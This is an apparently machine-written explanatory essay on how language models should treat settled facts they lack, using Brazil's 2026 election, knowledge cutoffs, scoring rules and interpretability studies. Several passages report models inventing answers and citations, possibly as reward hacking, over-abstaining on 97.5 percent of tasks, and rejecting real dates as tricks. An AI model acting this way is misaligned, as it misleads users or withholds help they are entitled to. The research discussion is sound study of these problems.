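# How an AI should reason about settled facts it cannot know

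## What a settled but unknown fact is

A settled fact is a matter whose answer already exists when someone asks about it, no matter who knows the answer, unlike an open question, whose outcome is still to come. People ask language models about both, and a model has no way of knowing many of the settled facts, such as an event too recent for its training data, the contents of a file the user forgot to attach, or a detail of somebody's private life. A question about one of these resembles a request for a forecast, but somebody may already know the answer, the user can often look it up, and a reply that denies that an event happened can be plainly false.

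Brazil's presidential election of October 2026 shows the difference between an open question and a settled fact that a model doesn't know. The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with training data that ends in June, according to the model's reference page, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Suppose that a user asks this model, without access to the web, to name the winner of the election, once in September and again in December. The model and the wording of the request are the same both times, but the election is undecided in September and settled by December. Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026) reports that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the incumbent, trailed Flávio Bolsonaro by about 45 percent to 47 in the first round on October 4, then won the runoff on October 25 by 51.78 percent to 48.22.

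Whether a matter is settled depends on the exact question. On October 10, it was settled who had led the first round, but not who would be the next president. When the polls closed on October 25, the votes had already fixed the result of the count, although nobody could name the winner for a few hours. The electoral court then announced that Lula's lead was unassailable, according to CBS News' *Lula wins fourth term as Brazil's president, beating Flávio Bolsonaro in runoff* (2026). Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for an annulment, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). So in early December the official count is settled, but who will take the oath on January 5, 2027 is strictly still open, although it will very likely be Lula.

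Research on forecasting supplies terms for the dates involved. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, distinguish the question date, when someone asks; the resolution date, when the outcome becomes fixed; and the model's knowledge cutoff. Call these *q*, *r* and *c*:

- If *r* ≤ *c*, the model may simply remember the outcome. Lee and colleagues criticise early studies that tested forecasting on events of this sort.
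- If *c* ≤ *q* < *r*, the question is open and any answer is a forecast.
- If *c* < *r* ≤ *q*, the fact is settled and the model's training data cannot contain it.

The paper gives the example of a question asked on December 12, 2023, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into Earth orbit and return it by June 2024. The outcome became fixed on March 14, 2024. A model with data up to November 30, 2023 can only forecast the outcome in December. If someone asks the same model in April, it still has to forecast, but a person who has read the news could correct its answer.

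### What a model has to work with

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this method through the GPT series of models. The weights hold what the model has learned about France as tendencies, such as a high probability for "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and not as a list of facts with dates and sources. The model answers a question one token at a time, each time assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens based on all the text so far. Developers usually add *fine-tuning*, which trains this base model further on example answers or by rewarding good ones. After that, the weights stay the same until the developer trains the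 model again.

The *training cutoff* is the date on which the training data ends. The *reliable cutoff* is the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge dependable. It can be earlier than the training cutoff because people keep writing about an event for months and years after it happens. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and a training cutoff of July 2025, so the model may have some patchy knowledge of an event from May 2025. The *gap* is the time between the reliable cutoff and when the question is asked. In December 2026, it is about six months for Fable 5.1 and 22 months for Haiku 4.5. Knowledge from before the cutoff is also uneven. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* explains that it is solid on subjects that many texts cover and thin on rare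 or niche ones.

Besides the user's question, two sources can give the model information from outside its weights. One is the *system prompt*, the instructions that the developer places before the conversation, which often include today's date. Without that date, the model has to estimate it. The other is web search, which lets the model send a query and receive the text of web pages. Search is a feature of the product around the model and may be absent. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an organisation's administrator can disable it. The same model may therefore answer the Brazilian question correctly in one application and lack the information to answer it in another.

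*Confabulation* is a specific, fluent answer that a model produces without any basis and presents as knowledge. The more common word in the literature is *hallucination*, which Yang and colleagues use for incorrect "facts" stated with high confidence. The two terms overlap, but a confabulation can be correct. A model that flatly names Lula in December, with no information about the vote, has confabulated and happens to be right, which is common when there are only two candidates. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the model does not have an answer. A *hedge* is wording that shows the reader how sure the model is, and it falls between confabulation and abstention.

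Anthropic (2026) asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often. Whether that is progress depends on how heavily wrong answers are weighted against right ones. Anthropic's own weighting favoured the newer model.

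*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent of them are correct. Token probabilities do not directly supply this confidence. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) points out that the joint probability of a whole response shrinks as the response gets longer, whether or not it is correct, so researchers have to estimate confidence in other ways. They often score confidence with the *Brier score*, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

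### The covered coin

Suppose nobody has tossed one fair coin yet, and somebody has tossed another and covered it with a hand. For a person who has not looked, the probability of heads is one half in both cases. A forecast of 50 percent is well calibrated in both and earns the same Brier score, 0.25. If only probability mattered, a model could treat the Brazilian question the same way in September and in December.

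The covered coin still differs from the other coin in ways that affect the answer. Anyone can lift the hand, so the best response may be to look, or to tell the asker where to look. The person who tossed the coin may have peeked, and may even be the one asking. The result can no longer change, so advice about how to influence it is useless.

The sentence "it has not happened yet" is also true of the first coin but false of the second. Likewise, a reply that the Brazilian election still lies ahead is correct in September but wrong in December, when a user who believes it is worse off than one who got no answer. "I do not have the result" is true in both months. A reply in September that the vote is over and the model merely lacks the result is also false. Questions can contain such errors too. A *false premise* is something untrue that a question takes for granted, as when a user asks why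 Bolsonaro won the runoff. A model that mistakes a settled matter for an open one can also reject a true premise. The most stubborn form of this is *date disbelief*, in which a model refuses to accept that the present is later than its training data and so treats real documents as fictional.

Unlike a coin hidden under a hand, most real events leave traces that shift the odds for anyone who comes across them. *Temporal asymmetries in inferring unobserved past and future events* reports experiments in which people inferred the missing parts of a story. In the main experiment, participants named 1.61 times as many events that matched the story when they inferred what had already happened as when they inferred what would happen next. In a replication, they named 4 times as many. A user's message in December may contain a trace of the election result, such as a passing mention of Lula's coming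 fourth term. The probability stays at its September value only until such a clue arrives.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Philosophers and statisticians have long had names for the two kinds of uncertainty that the coins illustrate. The University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* defines *aleatoric* (or aleatory) uncertainty as coming from chance or natural variation, and *epistemic* uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about where a roulette ball will land is aleatoric before the wheel spins, while uncertainty about whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile is only epistemic.

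In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, Fox and Ülkümen (2011) describe somebody drawing a ball from an urn with a known mix of colours and keeping it hidden. The draw changes the uncertainty about the ball's colour from purely aleatoric to purely epistemic, but the odds stay the same. Their example of both kinds at once is the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan. When Barack Obama ordered it, he put the odds that Osama bin Laden was living there at 55 to 45. Whether bin Laden lived there was a settled fact that Obama did not know, while the raid's success was still open and depended partly on machinery and luck.

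Uncertainty about an open question is usually partly epistemic, meaning that it comes from lacking information that already exists, and partly due to events that have not happened yet. In September, a voter wondering about the Brazilian result did not have the parties' private polling, and some of what would decide the vote had not happened. Once the result exists, all the remaining uncertainty is epistemic.

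Machine-learning papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" less consistently. Yang and colleagues list data and model as sources of uncertainty and then treat the aleatoric–epistemic split under the same heading, while Mao and colleagues set the split aside and estimate only whether a given response is correct. Different definitions can also classify the Brazilian question differently. By Fox and Ülkümen's account, the uncertainty in December is epistemic because the result can be known. An engineer who defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever more data of the same kind could not remove might call it aleatoric, since no amount of text from before June 2026 contains the winner. "Settled" and "open" avoid this difficulty because they describe the event rather than the model's data.

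### How people guess about the past and the future

People do not treat the two coins alike, even when the odds are equal. In a 1970 experiment by Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder, some participants bet on a die before rolling it and others bet after rolling it but before learning the number. Those who bet before rolling were more confident and staked significantly more money. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, a feeling that one can still influence a die that has not fallen.

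Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, doubted that explanation and ran an experiment that removed the chance of control. They offered 184 people a choice between two bets on a stock picked at random from the *Wall Street Journal*. One bet was on whether the stock would go up or down tomorrow, and the other was on whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without checking the paper. Either bet paid five dollars for a correct guess, and 67 percent chose tomorrow. Their *competence hypothesis* is that people like to bet where they feel knowledgeable, and that this feeling depends on what they know relative to what can be known. On this account, not knowing yesterday's price is uncomfortable because other people can know it. When you guess about the past, in their phrase, "you could be wrong right now", while a forecaster can only be wrong later.

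The preference is less stable than these results suggest. In *Guessing imagined and live chance events*, Robinson, Pendle and colleagues (2009) reproduced it with 71 students and 28 older adults who only imagined throwing a die, but it reversed when people watched or played a real game. In the live procedure that Rowley, McColgan and colleagues describe in *Guessing Chance Events*, each participant tried one round of guessing before the throw and one of guessing after it, then chose which to play again. Children, 15-year-olds and a group of 17 adults mostly chose to guess after the die had fallen. In *Agency affects adults', but not children's, guessing preferences*, Harris, Rowley and colleagues found that for adults the choice also depends on who throws. The competence hypothesis therefore fits imagined bets better than live ones.

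People also seem to commit more firmly to an answer when the fact is settled, even if they don't know it. Fox and Ülkümen describe a study in which children aged four to six had to catch a coloured block that would drop through one of two doors. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden, most put out only one tray, as though the existence of an answer were a reason to pick one. Adults showed a similar pattern in another study that Fox and Ülkümen cite, claiming complete certainty more than 15 times as often for general-knowledge questions as for upcoming basketball games.

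Language loosely follows the same distinction. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from the *New York Times* of 2008 and 2009. Writers and speakers used words of likelihood, such as "chance" or "probability", in 71 percent of the statements about future events and 45 percent of those about past ones. The rest used words of confidence, such as "sure" or "certain". In December, "60 percent sure that Lula won" is therefore clearer than "a 60 percent chance of a Lula victory", which may suggest that the vote is still to come.

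### Why the fact is missing

The obvious way to find out how the covered coin landed is to lift the hand. For a language model, the way to find out a fact depends on why the fact is unavailable, and the Brazilian election can illustrate each cause.

| Why the model lacks the fact | Example | Who has the answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It came after the training cutoff | Who won the runoff | The electoral court, any news site | Search, or say where the knowledge ends and where to check |
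| It is private | How the user's cousin voted | The cousin | Leave it to the people concerned |
| The input is missing | What a photograph of a results sheet shows, when no photograph arrived | The user | Say that it is missing and ask for it |
| Nobody recorded it | How many people gave up queuing at one polling place | No one | Say that no record exists, and offer an estimate labelled as one |

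Only the first cause involves time. A model trained on yesterday's news could identify the winner, but not the cousin's vote or the contents of the photograph. A search would settle the first case but can't reveal a secret ballot, and results about Brazilian voters in general may even lead a model to guess how the cousin voted. If the photograph is missing, the model should tell the user in one sentence, since the user can usually supply it at once.

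Unrecorded facts differ from other settled but unknown facts because no one can look them up. PBS News reported chaotic scenes at some polling places after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours. Some definite number of people presumably went home from a given queue that evening, and if nobody counted them, the number is settled but can't be recovered. A rough estimate from the length of the queue can still help if the reader can tell that it isn't a count. Of the reasons a fact might be unknown, the lack of a record is also the hardest to establish, because a search can find nothing simply because the query was poor.

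The causes can also occur together. If a user asks in December whether a cousin's vote helped the winner, the answer depends on who won, which is public, and how the cousin voted, which is private. An AI that refused the whole question would fail to tell the user who won, which it could find by searching.

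## Why models invent answers they do not have

In December 2026, a model that knows the date but has no search access can honestly answer the question about the Brazilian runoff in one sentence, by saying that the vote has taken place but the model does not have the result. Models often give a name and a vote share instead. One cause is what a base model learns from text, and another is how developers grade the finished model. Researchers have also started to find the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or declines.

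### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely discussed account of both causes. The paper was written mostly at OpenAI, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

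Birthdays are hard for a language model because nothing else predicts them. A model can learn spelling from many words and apply it to a new one, but text about other people does not help with one person's date of birth. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from plausible false ones. Any language model can also do the sorting, if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must then also write falsehoods:

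error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two correction terms

The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and base models tend to be well calibrated because the training objective pushes them that way.

For facts without a pattern, the minimum error rate depends on what share of them appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of a sample that appeared only once.

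An event after the training cutoff is an extreme case because the training data does not contain its outcome at all, yet a base model still has to continue the text. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The only information it could use was that such sentences usually end with a sport.

None of this forces a finished assistant to invent answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would imitate human text too badly to be a base model, but fine-tuning can pursue goals other than imitation. This leaves the question of why fine-tuning has not removed the problem.

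### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute invented answers to the way tests are graded. Under *binary grading*, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average, so it beats declining whenever *p* is above zero. On the Brazilian question, naming either finalist scores about half a point on average. Even an invented vote share to two decimal places, with perhaps one chance in a thousand of being right, scores better on average than an honest "I don't know".

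Suppose one model always signals when it is unsure, and another is identical except that it guesses in those cases. The guessing model ranks higher on every test with binary grading. Developers compare models on standard question sets called benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing false claims.

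A benchmark can also shape a model directly, when the model's developer uses the questions for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Any response without the matching number gets zero reward, so training never encourages the model to decline. The paper argues that the resulting habit of answering anyway carries over to tasks where declining would be correct.

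Web search reduces the number of guesses but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a model still scores better on average under binary grading by guessing than by admitting that the search failed.

### A penalty that makes declining pay

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. The developer picks a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, while a correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect this score from answering:

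*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats declining when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*, so the model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point for *t* = 0.5 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 points for *t* = 0.9. The table shows the average score from answering at three levels of confidence, compared with zero for declining.

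| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.10 | −3.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that gives Lula a 55 percent chance should name him under the lower threshold and decline under the higher one. For *t* = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.

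Partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one zero and "I don't know" earns *t*, answering gives a higher expected score only when *p*, the probability of being correct, exceeds *t*. Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold in its instructions. Otherwise, a model cannot determine how much caution the grading rewards, and no single model will perform best. They also want the penalty included in mainstream benchmarks, because they think a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

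### Signals for familiar names

The incentive argument treats the model as a test-taker with some level of confidence in its answers. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, investigate whether anything inside a model corresponds to that confidence.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for signals inside the model that were active for one group of names and inactive for the other, using *sparse autoencoders*, which break the model's internal state at each token into a large set of signals, only a few of them active at a time.

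They found such signals, mostly in the middle layers, and the best ones worked across all four kinds of names. In the smaller Gemma model, one signal is active on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another is active on unknown names, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

The signals also affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name signal could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist, but this effect was weaker. It reduced refusals only slightly in the smaller Gemma and not at all in Llama. The researchers had found the signals in the base model, yet the same signals changed what the chat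 model did, which suggests that fine-tuning gave a new use to a distinction the base model already made.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar arrangement, in which declining appears to be the default. A group of "can't answer" signals is active in any chat, and signals for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model therefore declines when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, but answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because the familiar name suppresses the default. When researchers activated the known-answer signals for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. These interventions had to be very strong to work, and turning on the unknown-name signals did not make the model decline the Jordan question, so the account is incomplete.

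### The commit–abstain circuit

Familiar-name signals help explain why a model declines to answer, but a model can have internal signals that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this failure in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), using ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion weights. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or lacked a document needed for one of the steps in answering.

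Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a *logit*. Nguyen and colleagues split the tokens into those that begin an admission of ignorance and the rest. Their *commit–abstain margin* is the highest score among the rest minus the highest score among the admissions. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

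The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question has the higher margin about 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet 27 percent of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, ranging from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst.

To find which parts of the model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each *attention head*, a part that carries information between tokens, and to each processing block that follows the heads. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open in one run and shut in another. A gate resists the push only if its part matters to the margin. A median of 5.2 percent of the parts had gates that resisted,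 and the researchers call this group the commit–abstain circuit.

The parts of the model that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers, and those that promote declining come later. By the time the later parts act, the earlier ones have often pushed the model too far toward answering for them to reverse it. Amplifying the later parts up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised wrongful refusals from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongful answers, whereas amplifying the answer-promoting parts tenfold brought wrongful refusals close to zero.

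Training a small classifier on the activity of the circuit's parts worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier decided correctly in 81.4 percent of cases, 12.2 points more than the margin alone, and reduced wrongful refusals to 12.7 percent. The circuit therefore contains some information about what the model can answer that is lost when the model adds everything up. The experiments did not include facts settled after a training cutoff. The models are also small by the standards of 2026, although the classifier also worked on two models with 27 and 35 billion weights.

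### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better grading cannot cure hallucination. In their view, a language model only continues patterns of words. It cannot withhold output, and its probabilities measure how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows something. Rewarding it for declining to answer would therefore teach it to produce refusals but give it no way to tell when they are warranted. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. They report that it prevented every false answer in their own tests.

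One reply is that a model that has to produce text can still decline, because "I don't know" is also text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn refusals as one more pattern, but deny that it has any internal grounds for using them. The interpretability results count against that denial, and so does a simpler test by Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025). In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, they asked a model whether it could answer a question and measured the probability of "yes" before it wrote anything. In a small model, their best version of this measure gave a weak signal, separating trivia questions the model could answer from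 those it could not about 65 percent of the time, again with 50 as chance.

Changing the reward can also make a model use such signals. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely declined to answer and was often wrong. After training that rewarded admitting uncertainty as highly as answering correctly, the model declined 55.2 percent of questions in a set about little-known facts. It mostly declined where it would have been wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. It gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. Ackermann and Emanuilov are still right that no reward can supply a missing fact.

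It is harder to establish whether rewards cause models to invent answers in the first place. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some base models and others at later stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after the later stages. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the later versions but not in the base models, and a request for a longer answer did not explain the whole difference.

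Both results fit the incentive account, since a grader who doesn't check citations will prefer an answer with more of them. But Naboulsi predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be largest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. Models that have learned to follow instructions might also supply citations because the user asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove the cause. The Qwen result comes from such a change, but it shows that a new reward can reduce invention, not that the old reward produced it.

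Rewarding a model for declining can also make it decline too often. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a model that wrote computer programs earned one point for passing the tests and a tenth of a point for abstaining. By the arithmetic above, abstaining should score higher on average only when the chance of success is below 10 percent. After training, the model abstained on 97.5 percent of the validation tasks and on all 400 tasks of a separate benchmark. By contrast, Qwen3-8B still answered nearly half of the questions about little-known facts, even though it received a full point for declining, which in theory makes refusing everything the best policy. The formula gives the best behaviour under a scoring rule, but a particular training run may not produce that behaviour.

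### A famous person in a new event

Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro are familiar names to any recent model, but a model whose training data ends in June has no record of who won their runoff. If familiar names suppress a model's default of declining to answer, the model should be especially likely to invent an answer when asked about the runoff. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test questions about well-known people in events after the cutoff.

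Ferrando and colleagues tested models on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the unknown-name signal was active on 53 to 76 percent of the titles and the known-name signal on 6 to 22 percent. So the models register many new names as unfamiliar, though far from all. This evidence is close to the case here but doesn't match it exactly, because a Brazilian president's name is not new in the way these titles were.

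In the other finding, Claude 3.5 Haiku lacked a fact about a familiar person, though no new event was involved. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. The known-name signals were active for Karpathy, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too.

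The wording of a question may have the opposite effect. Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal in a Gemma chat model that responds to phrases about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as "remains under investigation". The signal is stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. A date such as "October 2026" in the question might trigger a similar signal. To find out, researchers could ask about the same famous people in events before and after the cutoff, and compare both the signals and the answers.

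### Invention and denial

A model that lacks a settled fact can invent the missing details, for example by reporting that Bolsonaro won an election with 52.3 percent of the vote. It can also wrongly state that the election has not taken place yet.

When a model invents an answer, it adds something its training data doesn't contain. When it denies that an event has happened, it is probably following that data too closely. Text from before June 2026 describes the Brazilian election as a future event, and the model repeats that description. A model can make both errors in one reply, for example by saying that the vote is still to come and citing a poll that never existed.

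Denial is easy to mistake for caution because it gives no result and often sounds modest. A grader that only checks whether the model named a winner could count denial as an abstention and reward it. Training on questions that nobody can answer carries a similar risk because "this cannot be known yet" is a good reply to many of them but false about the runoff. A model can also give a bad reason for a justified refusal. In one experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, a Gemma model declined to give a basketball player's birthplace, saying it had no access to real-time information, although a birthplace does not change.

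The penalty formula can also cover denial if the grader treats "it has not happened" as an answer that can be wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, a model should then give that answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident that the event is still in the future. That confidence depends on the model's estimate of today's date.

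## Working out the date and how much may have changed

Before a model answers a question about the world, it needs to estimate today's date, when its own knowledge ends, and how likely the answer is to have changed since then. Text from before June 2026 already gives the dates of both rounds of the Brazilian election, so if the system prompt gives the date as December 5, the model can infer that the vote has taken place without having seen any reports of it. If it instead assumes that it is still June, it will describe the election as upcoming, even if the rest of its reasoning is careful.

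### Where the date comes from

The system prompt is usually the best source for the current date, but the date in it can be outdated. A developer may have typed it in months ago and forgotten about it, or the conversation may have gone on for days. A model with access to a computer's clock can check it when the date matters, which is safer in long tasks.

Users also reveal the date, either directly or through a remark such as "now that the runoff is over". The emails, invoices, log files and news articles they share usually carry dates too, but a dated document only sets a lower limit. If an article is dated November 12, 2026, the conversation is taking place on that day or later, perhaps much later. Among several documents, the latest is the most informative, as long as its date is when it was written and not a future date it mentions, such as the end of a lease in 2030.

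When sources disagree, the model should consider which error is more likely. If the system prompt gives a date in June and the user pastes an article from November, an outdated prompt would explain both dates. A date later than the training data is not a sign of error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's release date is a strict upper limit on its cutoff, so every question from the public arrives after the training data ends. A model that rejects a date because it has no record of that period, as one of Google's Gemini models did, mistakes the normal situation for evidence of a trick.

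### An estimate without a clock

Sometimes nothing in the conversation gives the date, so the model has to guess. A short calculation shows why it should not default to the end of its training data, though that is the latest period it has any information about.

Suppose a developer releases a model three months after its cutoff, and people use it evenly over the following year. Their questions arrive 3 to 15 months after the cutoff, with an average of 3 + 12/2 = 9 months. If the model assumes no time has passed since the cutoff, it will be wrong about the date every time, by nine months on average.

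Claude Fable 5.1, with its June cutoff and September release, fits these numbers closely. Anthropic promises to keep it available until at least September 1, 2027. Four months of that year of availability fall in 2026 and eight in 2027. If people use the model evenly throughout, its best guess at the current year is 2027, which its training data covers only in plans and predictions. That guess would be wrong until January, but a guess of 2026 would be wrong twice as often.

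The delay between cutoff and release varies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a January 2026 cutoff and a June 9 release for that earlier model, so the same calculation gives an average of about 11 months. A search-marketing guide, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), lists a delay of about 16 months for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which would make the average 22 months.

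Use is also uneven over time. By November 2026, Anthropic was recommending Fable 5.2 in place of 5.1, and users who switch early shorten the average gap between the older model's training cutoff and its use. Companies that build a model into a product and leave it there lengthen that average. The average still cannot fall below the delay between cutoff and release. A model without a date should therefore assume that most of a year has passed, possibly more, and revise that estimate as soon as a clue appears. If a user asks what year it is, a best guess with its basis is more useful than just saying that the model cannot know.

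### Why the cutoff is not one clean line

The estimate counts from the training cutoff, which is less exact than a single published date makes it seem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains that developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable. They do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later.

Some developers give more than one cutoff date. Anthropic lists a reliable cutoff and a training cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 that are five months apart, and *Vibenix* (2026), a paper on software packaging, interprets the later one as the end of the fine-tuning data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports a wider gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra, where the main body of training text ends in September 2025 but the data for later training extends to May 2026. Such a model might have learned an isolated fact from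 the spring of 2026 but lack most of the news from the winter before. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

Even the main body of a model's training text has no single cutoff date. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's *perplexity* on every version. The better a model predicts a text, the lower its perplexity, and the month with the lowest perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia. One open model, RedPajama, had training data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

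Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found two causes. Much of the text came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages whose new editions contain many old pages. The software that removes duplicates also missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data dated from before 2023. Models trained on a different collection, the Pile, closely matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia because the Pile's makers had deliberately included that version three times.

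The method also correctly identified where the data ended for *New York Times* articles, which accumulate over time instead of being rewritten. Old copies are therefore most harmful for subjects whose pages people keep revising, which are often the subjects where the answer changes. A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still know later facts, but the older version outweighs the newer ones. The evidence is firmest for open models. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those results.

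Recent models also favor older text. *ViAdminShift* (2026) examined questions about Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which redrew the country's map. On one set of questions, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89 percent of the time when the prompt had no date. Even models with knowledge of a change usually gave the old answer to a plainly worded question, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the errors. The paper suggests that older text about the former map may dominate the training data, though it did not measure this.

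A model's coverage of events also thins out before its cutoff. *NeoQA* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, on weekly news quizzes without letting it look anything up. Its accuracy dropped sharply on news from around March 2023 onward, about nine months before the cutoff. Even on news from after the cutoff, its accuracy stayed above the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the four options.

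### Two notions of the current year

A model can have the correct date in its system prompt and still produce text that fits an earlier year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University studied this with two tasks in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

The *associative* task uses verb tense. The model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there", and a high probability for "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. The researchers repeated this for a range of years and compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the present and future verbs are more probable is the model's associative current year, or *tense year*. The *declarative* task asks for the year directly, in ten different wordings, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. The average answer is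 the *stated year*.

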